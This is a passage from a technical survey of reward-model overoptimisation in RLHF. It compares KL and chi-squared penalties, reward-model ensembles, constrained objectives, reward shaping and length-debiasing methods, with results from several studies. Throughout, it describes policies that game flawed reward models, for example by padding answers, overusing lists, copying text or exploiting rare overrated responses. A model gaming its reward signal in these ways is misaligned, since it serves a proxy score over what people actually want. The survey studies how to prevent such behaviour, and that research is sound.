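$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

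In the first example, the ratio for the overrated response is ten million and the policy gives that response 1% of the time, so the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can change by at most

$$(\text{standard deviation of the error under the reference policy}) \times \sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

If that response is the reward model's only error, the standard deviation is about 0.032 and the square root is about 316. Their product is 10, which matches the false gain.

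The comparison is fair if each limit is just high enough to allow best-of-4 sampling, which requires 0.64 nats of KL or a chi-squared divergence of about 1.3. Under that KL limit, a policy could give the overrated response 3.9% of the time, for a false gain of 39 points. Under the chi-squared limit, it could do so about once in 28,000 responses, for a false gain of 0.04 points.

The protection depends on the error having finite variance. If the chance of a score above t shrank only as 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the construction above would work against a chi-squared limit too. A chi-squared penalty also discourages rare excellent responses as strongly as rare bad ones.

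In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this approach using Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). They consider rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scaling. When θ is below 1, such rewards can be heavy-tailed but still have finite variance. They prove that a Rényi limit then keeps the expected reward finite, whereas a KL limit may not. They also show that the best-of-n reward grows at most roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = ½, going from 10 samples to 1,000 could multiply the reward by about nine, compared with 1.7 for a normal distribution.

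In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. But the researchers had either made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked them with chosen tokens. The results therefore support using these penalties, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have the problem the penalties address.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make no assumption about tails beyond finite variance, and don't require independence. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

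$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much of the proxy gain it can supply. Any gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain took a divergence of 4, the bound would be negative, so it would no longer guarantee an improvement.

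The guarantee can also miss a real improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

The researchers tested several penalties in a language model experiment, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty:

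| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. Without one, the policy lost 7.2 points, while the two penalties produced gains of 0.44 and 0.57. The difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the clearer advantage of chi-squared is its consistency. The main comparison does not include an unpenalised run that was stopped early, which might have avoided much of the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a policy could exploit the large reward model with enough optimisation, so that model is an imperfect standard.

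They found larger differences in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in each action didn't improve on the reference policy, even when the penalty used chi-squared divergence. Slightly lower doses looked harmless individually but together led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the whole distribution of states and actions worked much better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they may not be for agents that act over many turns.

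### When the comparisons leave the reward undecided

A reward model can also be wrong because its training data did not cover the responses that matter. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Its algorithm, χPO, changes one function in DPO to apply both a chi-squared and a KL penalty.

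The paper illustrates the problem with four possible responses and n comparisons. One response has a true reward of ½ and a probability of ½ under the reference policy. Two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a probability of 1/(2n). The fourth has a true reward of 0 and takes the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and a fitted reward model may then confuse the two.

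Suppose that happens with n = 1,000. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With both penalties at the same β, the optimal policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and the reliable one 99%, for an expected true reward of 0.50. The KL penalty allows a probability ratio of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the range of the reward, while the combined penalty allows only about 1 + R/β.

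Tuning β would remove most of the difference in this small example, because a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.145 reaches 0.47. Huang and colleagues also give a more complex construction in which every β fails.

The main theorem for χPO guarantees that it comes close to any policy that the data covers well. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of such a policy grows with (1 + χ²)/ε², where χ² is the value for that policy. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if the best policy is well covered.

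The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reference policy wrote the compared responses, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. Its bound on the shortfall also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which penalty scales well than about how many comparisons a developer needs.

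### Separating reward error from KL error

Developers sometimes clip the estimated KL penalty to keep rare extreme values from destabilising training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective as measured in training and the one based on the true reward and exact KL. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails. The log-ratio is clipped to between −τ and τ, and there are n prompts with K responses each. The gap has three parts:

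| Part | Source | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Too few prompts and responses, made worse by a variable KL estimate | $(1+2\beta\tau)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$ |
| Reward shift error | The reward model | $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\times$ (root-mean-square reward error on training data) |
| Clipping error | The KL estimate | β times the average change that clipping makes to the log-ratio |

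The first bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It equals 0.14 when β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, with 1,000 prompts and four responses per prompt. Half of this comes from the KL estimate, because 2βτ = 1. More responses per prompt would lower the bound only to 0.09, because the number of prompts still limits it. A smaller τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, which doesn't shrink with more data.

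The reward shift error remains even if the KL estimate is perfect. The bound on this error depends on the chi-squared divergence between the policy's output and the reward model's training data. If the typical reward error on that data is 0.1, a divergence of 8 allows an average error of up to 0.3 on the policy's responses. A divergence of 99 allows an error of up to 1, which is the full range of the reward, so the bound no longer limits the error.

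### How far the guarantees reach

Policies trained with RLHF usually move much too far for these guarantees to be informative. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so the multiplier √(1 + χ²) is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The multiplier can be 3 or less only if the KL distance is at most 2.2 nats. The 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation policy that labellers preferred was 14 nats from the reference policy, so its multiplier is at least about 1,100 if the reward model's training data came from the reference policy.

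The correlation bound stays useful for longer with best-of-n sampling. Suppose the scores are normal and the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.8. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by about 1.8 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 7.3, and the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.2. If the errors were normal and independent of the true reward, the actual gain would be 1.4, and it would still be rising at best-of-64, where the bound is already negative.

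The success of RLHF at 14 nats must therefore depend on something these bounds leave out, such as a reward model whose errors are smaller or harder to exploit on the responses that training reaches. Tightening the limit until the bounds apply would prevent most of the policy change that produced the gains. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts the use of a flawed proxy without correcting it, and argues for improving the reward signal directly. The same objection applies to chi-squared regularisation, which limits rare responses more strictly but also does not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

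## Repairing the reward model compared with tightening the penalty

Training several reward models and combining their scores can improve the reward signal without new labels. Researchers can pair such an ensemble with any KL penalty, so they can compare a single reward model with an ensemble under both weak and strong penalties. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on language models.

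### Three ways to combine scores

For k reward models that give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, they compared three rules:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{weighted}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \frac{w}{k}\sum_{i}\,(r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Mean scoring averages the reward models' scores, and worst-case scoring uses the lowest one. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts w times the variance of the scores from the average, so a response gets a lower score if the reward models disagree about it.

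In the three-response example, an error raised the score of the bad response C from −4 to 4, while the good response B scored 1. The table gives C's combined score when some of five reward models make that error:

| Models that overrate C | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −2.4 | −4 | −7.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4 | −4 | −2.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging keeps C's score below B's when one model scores C wrongly, but not when four do. Worst-case scoring works as long as one model scores C correctly, though it also lowers the scores of good responses that a single model underrates. If all five models make the same error, none of the rules helps.

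### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the proxies had 44 million parameters, and AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

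The best-of-n results compare reward models at equal KL distance. At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Among the ensemble methods, only mean scoring with noisy labels led to overoptimisation. These percentage gains depend on where the gold score's zero point is, and the head-to-head results are more modest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher than a single reward model's about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure was 72% to 74%.

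The PPO results can be set out by reward model and penalty:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Overoptimisation | Overoptimisation | No overoptimisation, but a much lower gold reward |
| Worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble | Less overoptimisation | No overoptimisation, and no notable loss of gold reward | Gold reward at least as high as with a single model |

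The ensemble only partly replaced the penalty. It prevented overoptimisation with a β one twentieth as large, but some overoptimisation remained at β = 0, and removing it without losing gold reward required both the ensemble and the penalty.

Coste and colleagues plotted the PPO curves against KL distance, but compared final policies after 3,000 training steps, when the policies could be at different KL distances. They also estimated KL as half the squared log-ratio, which exaggerates large distances, so their PPO distances are not comparable with those in most other studies.

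The reward models' disagreement helps explain why the conservative rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about two and a half times its starting value during PPO when the scores were averaged, but grew by only about 20% with uncertainty-weighted scoring. Ordinary validation would not have identified the vulnerable reward models. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

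Sample answers suggest what the gold reward measured. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model gave a long answer that repeatedly said the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the conservative ensembles avoided most of the repetition, but put the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city. The repetitive answer said 10 miles, closer to the true distance of about 14. This is only one prompt, but it shows that an answer can become more readable without becoming more accurate.

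### The same comparison in numbers

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons, and they published results for every combination of reward model and β. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. A "finetune ensemble" contains five reward models from one pretrained model, and a "pretrain ensemble" contains one reward model from each of the five pretrained models.

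The Bradley–Terry formula leaves each reward model's zero point arbitrary for every prompt, which would make the lowest or median score meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The next table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles are pretrain ensembles that use the median score.

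| Size of each reward model | Single, β = 0.01 | Single, β = 0.03 | Ensemble, β = 0.01 | Ensemble, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −0.46 | −0.87 | −0.32 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 2.03 |

With the smallest reward models, tripling β added about 1.3 points and switching to an ensemble added 0.9, but doing both added only 1.5 because the two changes prevented much of the same damage. With the largest reward models, switching to an ensemble added 0.7 points, while tripling β lowered the score with either a single model or an ensemble of five. At every size, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so the two changes are partial substitutes.

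A fairer comparison gives each reward model its best β. Among the five values tested, from 0.01 to 0.5, that was 0.1 for the smallest single model, 0.03 for the middle one and 0.01 for the largest. As in the TÜLU experiments, better reward models worked best with weaker penalties. At these values of β, the single models scored −0.40, 1.51 and 1.73. The best ensemble scores were −0.32, 2.01 and 2.43, so ensembling added 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Tuning β could therefore replace almost all of the benefit of an ensemble when the reward models were poor, but not when they were good. Using a larger reward model mattered more than tuning β or ensembling, since going from 220 million to 770 million parameters added 1.9 points to the best single-model score.

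These scores compare runs with equal β, not equal KL distance. Eisenstein and colleagues also plotted reward against KL distance, and pretrain ensembles again gave a better trade-off. They trained a separate policy for each β until it had roughly converged, whereas Coste and colleagues took each curve from a single training run. A policy partway through training may not be the best achievable at its KL distance, so separate runs measure the frontier better.

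The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models and may share their errors, so the team also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2's judgements also favoured the ensembles but showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling at large KL distances.

### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such members make similar mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used one 3-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, which raised that model's average score from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from the same pretrained model gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, while those from other pretrained models gave them 2.35. Two reward models with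 the same pretraining picked the same best summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining. All the reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so the differences appeared only once selection had pushed the outputs away from the training data.

Ensemble diversity also improved the results. In best-of-64 sampling, where the KL distance is again equal, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used mean scoring, and the T5 model judged the summaries.

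But even pretrain ensembles did not prevent five habits that the researchers found by inspecting trained policies. The assistant answered in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. On a news task where the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits (last row of the first table). Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members all extrapolate in the same way.

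A KL penalty may not prevent such habits either. If the SFT model wrote lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% while keeping everything else in proportion would cost only

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.08} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.92} \approx 0.6 \text{ nats}.$$

Any KL budget large enough for a useful improvement would allow this.

Pretraining five reward models takes a lot of compute, which ensembles can reduce by sharing more parameters between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter model and reports about the same gold reward as three separate models, with less overoptimisation than a single one. But the gold model is a larger member of the same OPT family, so it may miss errors that the whole family shares. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with a separate low-rank correction for each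 member resisted reward hacking better than those that varied only the output layer.

### Refreshing the reward model

New comparisons from the current policy can correct an error that all the existing reward models share, because a policy that exploits the error produces many examples of it. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces C once in a thousand responses, so only 0.2% of pairs would compare C with another response. After training on the flawed reward at β = 0.5, half of all pairs would do so, and labellers would quickly reveal the error.

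Collecting more comparisons repairs the reward model only when labellers recognise the mistake. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copied sentences, so more comparisons from them would have reinforced the copying.

According to *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 2 went through five reward model iterations. As with Bai and colleagues' weekly updates, Llama 2's success does not show how much refreshing the reward model contributed. Measuring that would require training policies with and without refreshing at several values of β. The best β would probably be lower with refreshing, because the policy could move further before leaving the range that the comparisons cover. Coste and colleagues never refreshed their reward models, and they left open whether an ensemble would still help if they had.

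### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

A developer can also keep an imperfect reward model and stop optimising for its score at the point where higher scores no longer mean better output. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this the proxy point. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching that reply's intent, such as asking or informing. They measured quality by averaging other automatic metrics for the wording and diversity of the text, with no human ratings.

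In the paper's experiments, training on either reward alone without a KL penalty raised quality at first and then lowered it. The best combination of the two scores differed from the scores at which quality peaked in these separate runs, because the rewards are correlated and pursuing one also changes the other. This combination was found by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. The paper also introduces a method that searches for it within a single run, though the method still requires regular measurements of quality.

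One of their objectives reverses the usual roles of reward and KL. The policy stays as close to the reference as possible, provided that its expected reward reaches a target θ. Training adjusts a multiplier μ, which rises when the reward is below the target and falls when it is above, and the policy maximises

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mu\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \theta\big).$$

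Dividing by μ gives the ordinary penalised objective with β = 1/μ, apart from a constant. With a single reward model and exact optimisation, a reward target therefore gives the same policy as a suitable KL penalty. In the three-response example, setting a target of 0.54 for the flawed proxy reward has the same effect as setting β to about 1.3, and both give a true reward of 0.41. The target may be easier to choose, but it can't improve the reward model. Dai and colleagues adapted the method to this single-reward case, using a language model as the reward model.

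With two rewards, each has its own multiplier, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\mu_1 r_1 + \mu_2 r_2}$. Training can then stop increasing one reward at its limit and keep increasing the other, which a KL penalty on a fixed sum of the two cannot do. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods prevented overoptimisation and improved their quality measure. Their comparison does not hold KL distance equal across methods, because standard PPO has a KL limit and most of the new methods have reward targets instead.

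*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a similar multiplier for a reward that has been split into a sound part and an exploited part. The multiplier rises whenever the exploited part exceeds a ceiling. The simplest version drops the exploited part and keeps a KL penalty, so it both repairs the reward and restrains the policy.

### A penalty on the model's internal activity

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the KL penalty with one based on energy loss in the policy's last layer. They define a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering it minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. Energy loss rose during PPO and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, takes the difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's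 on the same prompt, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

Testing EPPO against policies trained in several other ways also lets us compare KL penalties with better reward models indirectly. The table gives EPPO's win rate with Llama 3 8B, counting ties as half a win. A lower figure means a stronger opponent. The opponents include a policy trained with *InfoRM* (2024), a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences.

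| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 81.5% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 84.5% | 84% | 78% | 76.5% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 74% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| PPO, worst-case ensemble | 66.5% | 75% | 61% | 69% |
| PPO, uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 74.5% | 76% | 64% | 58% |
| PPO, InfoRM | 59.5% | 64% | 57% | 56.5% |

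The policy trained without a KL penalty did worse against EPPO than the SFT model did on three of the four tests. Adding the penalty improved it on all four. Replacing the reward model also helped on all four, apparently with no KL penalty in those runs. InfoRM helped more than the penalty on three tests and about as much on harmlessness. The ensembles did clearly worse than the penalty on harmlessness but as well or better on the other tests.

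Comparing two methods by their win rates against a shared opponent is only a rough guide, because the method with the higher win rate may still lose to the other directly. The main comparison also did not match the policies' KL distances. GPT-4 was the main judge, with additional checks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people. The KL baseline might have done better with a different β.

The study also combined the repaired reward model, InfoRM, with an energy-loss penalty on the policy, which is different from a KL penalty. This combination had win rates of 61% to 72.5% over InfoRM alone, so the repaired reward model still had errors worth guarding against.

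### Flattening high rewards

Reward shaping changes the scores that the policy trains on but leaves the reward model as it is. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. The shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. By default, the method averages this probability over ten reference responses. At the start of training, an extra point of score raises the shaped reward by about 0.25. Once a response scores five points above the reference response, another point adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

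In the three-response example, the flawed model scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 4, and shaping turns these into about 0.43, 0.66 and 0.97. C still ranks first, but its lead over B shrinks from three times B's lead over A to about 1.3 times. The highest true reward for any β rises from 0.41 to about 0.60, whereas correcting the error raises it to nearly 1. With a very small β, the optimal policy would still almost always choose C.

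In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Ordinary PPO ended with a win rate of 0.4% against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, or 0.1% after adjusting for length. PPO with the shaped reward reached 70.8% after the same adjustment. But the KL coefficient β was only 0.005 in both runs. In a separate test on the unshaped reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did capping the reward. The main experiment therefore compares shaping with an almost unrestrained policy, and it doesn't show that shaping beats a well-chosen KL penalty. The researchers also didn't match the KL distances of the two runs.

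In later experiments with GPT-5-nano as the judge, ordinary PPO collapsed with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not with Qwen3 4B, where shaping made little difference. Shaping also had a smaller effect with GRPO than with PPO. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that part of the benefit comes from stabilising the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which GRPO does not have. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's verdicts. They preferred the shaped policy's responses in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They checked only the policy trained with shaping, so their check does not show whether people prefer shaping to a KL penalty.

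Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave them more time to stop training before quality fell.

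## Length, diversity and retained abilities

Most of the gains described so far are win rates, and a model can win more comparisons just by writing longer answers. A win rate also uses one response per prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the model still gives varied answers, and it covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. A KL penalty that lowers the win rate by a few points could still be worth having if it preserves something the comparison doesn't measure.

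### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from longer responses. They trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA and β = 0.04 on three kinds of comparison: people's choices between WebGPT answers, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies. Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

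The researchers sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared the PPO and SFT models' rewards within each band. Gains within bands accounted for 2% of the total reward gain on web questions, 27% in conversation and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from the PPO model writing longer responses, which received higher rewards. The figures for web and technical questions are rough, because few PPO responses were as short as the SFT model's.

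They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length L was 156 tokens for web questions, 250 for technical questions and 120 for conversation. With a target of 120, a 60-token reply scores 0.5 and a 120-token reply scores 1, regardless of content. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared each model's responses to 500 prompts with the SFT model's. The table shows win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

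| Method | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula matched the learned reward models to within the sampling error of about two points. A 58% win rate over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise good content, since a reward that only counts tokens can produce the same figure. Length may also explain some of the gain in earlier results that used AlpacaFarm's judges, such as the comparison of LLaMA 7B policies with and without a penalty, where optimising the reward clearly raised the win rate. The problem was less severe in Stiennon and colleagues'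 human evaluation of summaries, where length explained only about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised models.

A judge's preference for long answers can't explain all the results in the table either. On web questions and in conversation, the longest of eight SFT responses was longer than the length-trained policy's response but won less often. Training on length must have changed something besides length.

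Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding and repetition are improbable under the SFT model, so a penalised policy has to reach the target length more naturally, perhaps by adding detail. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 13 points in conversation, far more than noise, but by only 3 and 1 points on the other two tasks.

The closed-form optimum doesn't predict this improvement in content. If the reward depends only on length, the optimal policy changes how often each length occurs but keeps the SFT model's distribution of responses at each length. Any new descriptive style would have to come from the way PPO approaches the optimum. Alternatively, the longest of eight responses may often be rambling, which would make it a poor baseline. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

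### Raising β or changing the comparisons

The same study tested whether tripling β to 0.12 or changing the reward model's training data would reduce the length effect. "Balancing" discards comparisons until the preferred response is longer as often as it is shorter, and by similar amounts. "Augmentation" adds comparisons in which a response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. The win rates in this table are against the standard PPO policy.

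| Change | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| β = 0.12 | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Balanced comparisons | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Augmented comparisons | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| SFT model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |

Tripling β removed most of the extra length on web questions but almost none on the other two tasks, and it more than halved PPO's advantage over the SFT model on all three. It did not consistently shift the optimisation towards content. The share of the reward gain that occurred within length bands rose to 15% on web questions and 57% on technical ones, but fell to 19% in conversation.

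This fits the formula for the optimal policy, in which a larger β weakens the effect of the whole reward, not just its effect on length.

On technical questions, balancing the reward model's training comparisons by length produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and still beat standard PPO. This is good evidence for working on the reward first, but the result held on only one of three tasks. On the conversation task, both changes to the comparisons made the policy worse. With balanced web comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences correctly only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and the paper reports no policy trained on it.

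Balancing can fail because length is easier to learn than much of what makes an answer good, so the bias doesn't depend only on how many preferred responses are longer. The imbalance in the original pairs was mild: always choosing the longer response would be right for 56% to 63% of them. But when Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training, the reward models' predictions for most pairs stayed close to even. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

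### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model designed to isolate this bias. It has two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, and their sum has to predict people's choices in the usual way. An extra loss separates them:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimising this expression drives the correlation with length towards zero for the quality score and towards one for the length score. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. Policy training then uses only the quality score, $r_Q$.

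The team trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons of assistant responses, starting from Vicuna-7B. A standard measure of rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs shows that some bias remained:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response |
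|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Even without the length score, the reward model was wrong more than half the time when people preferred the shorter response. The training loss measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, so it can be zero while the reward model still tends to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of that tendency may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more useful content.

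To evaluate policies, the team plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average response length and compared the best score that each method reached at each length. This controls for length, just as comparing policies at equal KL distance controls for the amount of optimisation. Above 210 tokens, policies trained on ODIN's quality score did better than those trained on a standard reward model, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm. The team did more runs with the standard reward model, including some with reward clipping and length penalties, so choosing the best runs favoured it over ODIN.

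A larger β prevented excessive length in these experiments, but it brought the policy closer to the SFT model and lowered its score. Once the team clipped the rewards, changing β made little difference.

Eight students also compared responses from policies matched for response length. At all three lengths tested, they preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty, by a wider margin for longer responses. The study was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but it provides evidence from human raters that a better reward can improve content when length is equal.

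The method requires a developer to identify a bias and measure it. Length is easy to count, but correcting a habit such as answering everything in lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues found even with ensembles, would need another measure and another output. There may also be habits that nobody has noticed, which the method could not target.

### How RLHF narrows a model's responses

A policy that always gives the same good answer can have the same win rate as one that gives many equally good answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) measured diversity by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and comparing their wording, their meaning, and how often their sentences implied or contradicted one another.

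RLHF greatly reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt compared with SFT. On some measures, it also made responses to different prompts more alike. Win rates don't measure this loss of variety. GPT-4 judged the RLHF models better than the SFT models, both on prompts like the training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF generalised better overall, particularly when the test prompts differed most from the training ones.

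The KL penalty on these policies (β = 0.05) did not prevent the loss. The optimal policy for that β is itself quite narrow, because it raises the labellers' odds to the twentieth power. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and labellers prefer the first 53% of the time, the optimal policy gives the first about 11 times as often, even though hardly any labeller would object to the second.

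Responses with equal rewards keep the relative proportions they had in the SFT model. If the SFT model gives one of two equally excellent answers 99 times as often as the other, the ratio stays 99 to 1 at every β. A KL-regularised objective can therefore favour a narrow set of responses even when training works perfectly and the reward model is accurate.

Splitting the KL divergence into two terms shows where its effect on variety comes from:

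$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

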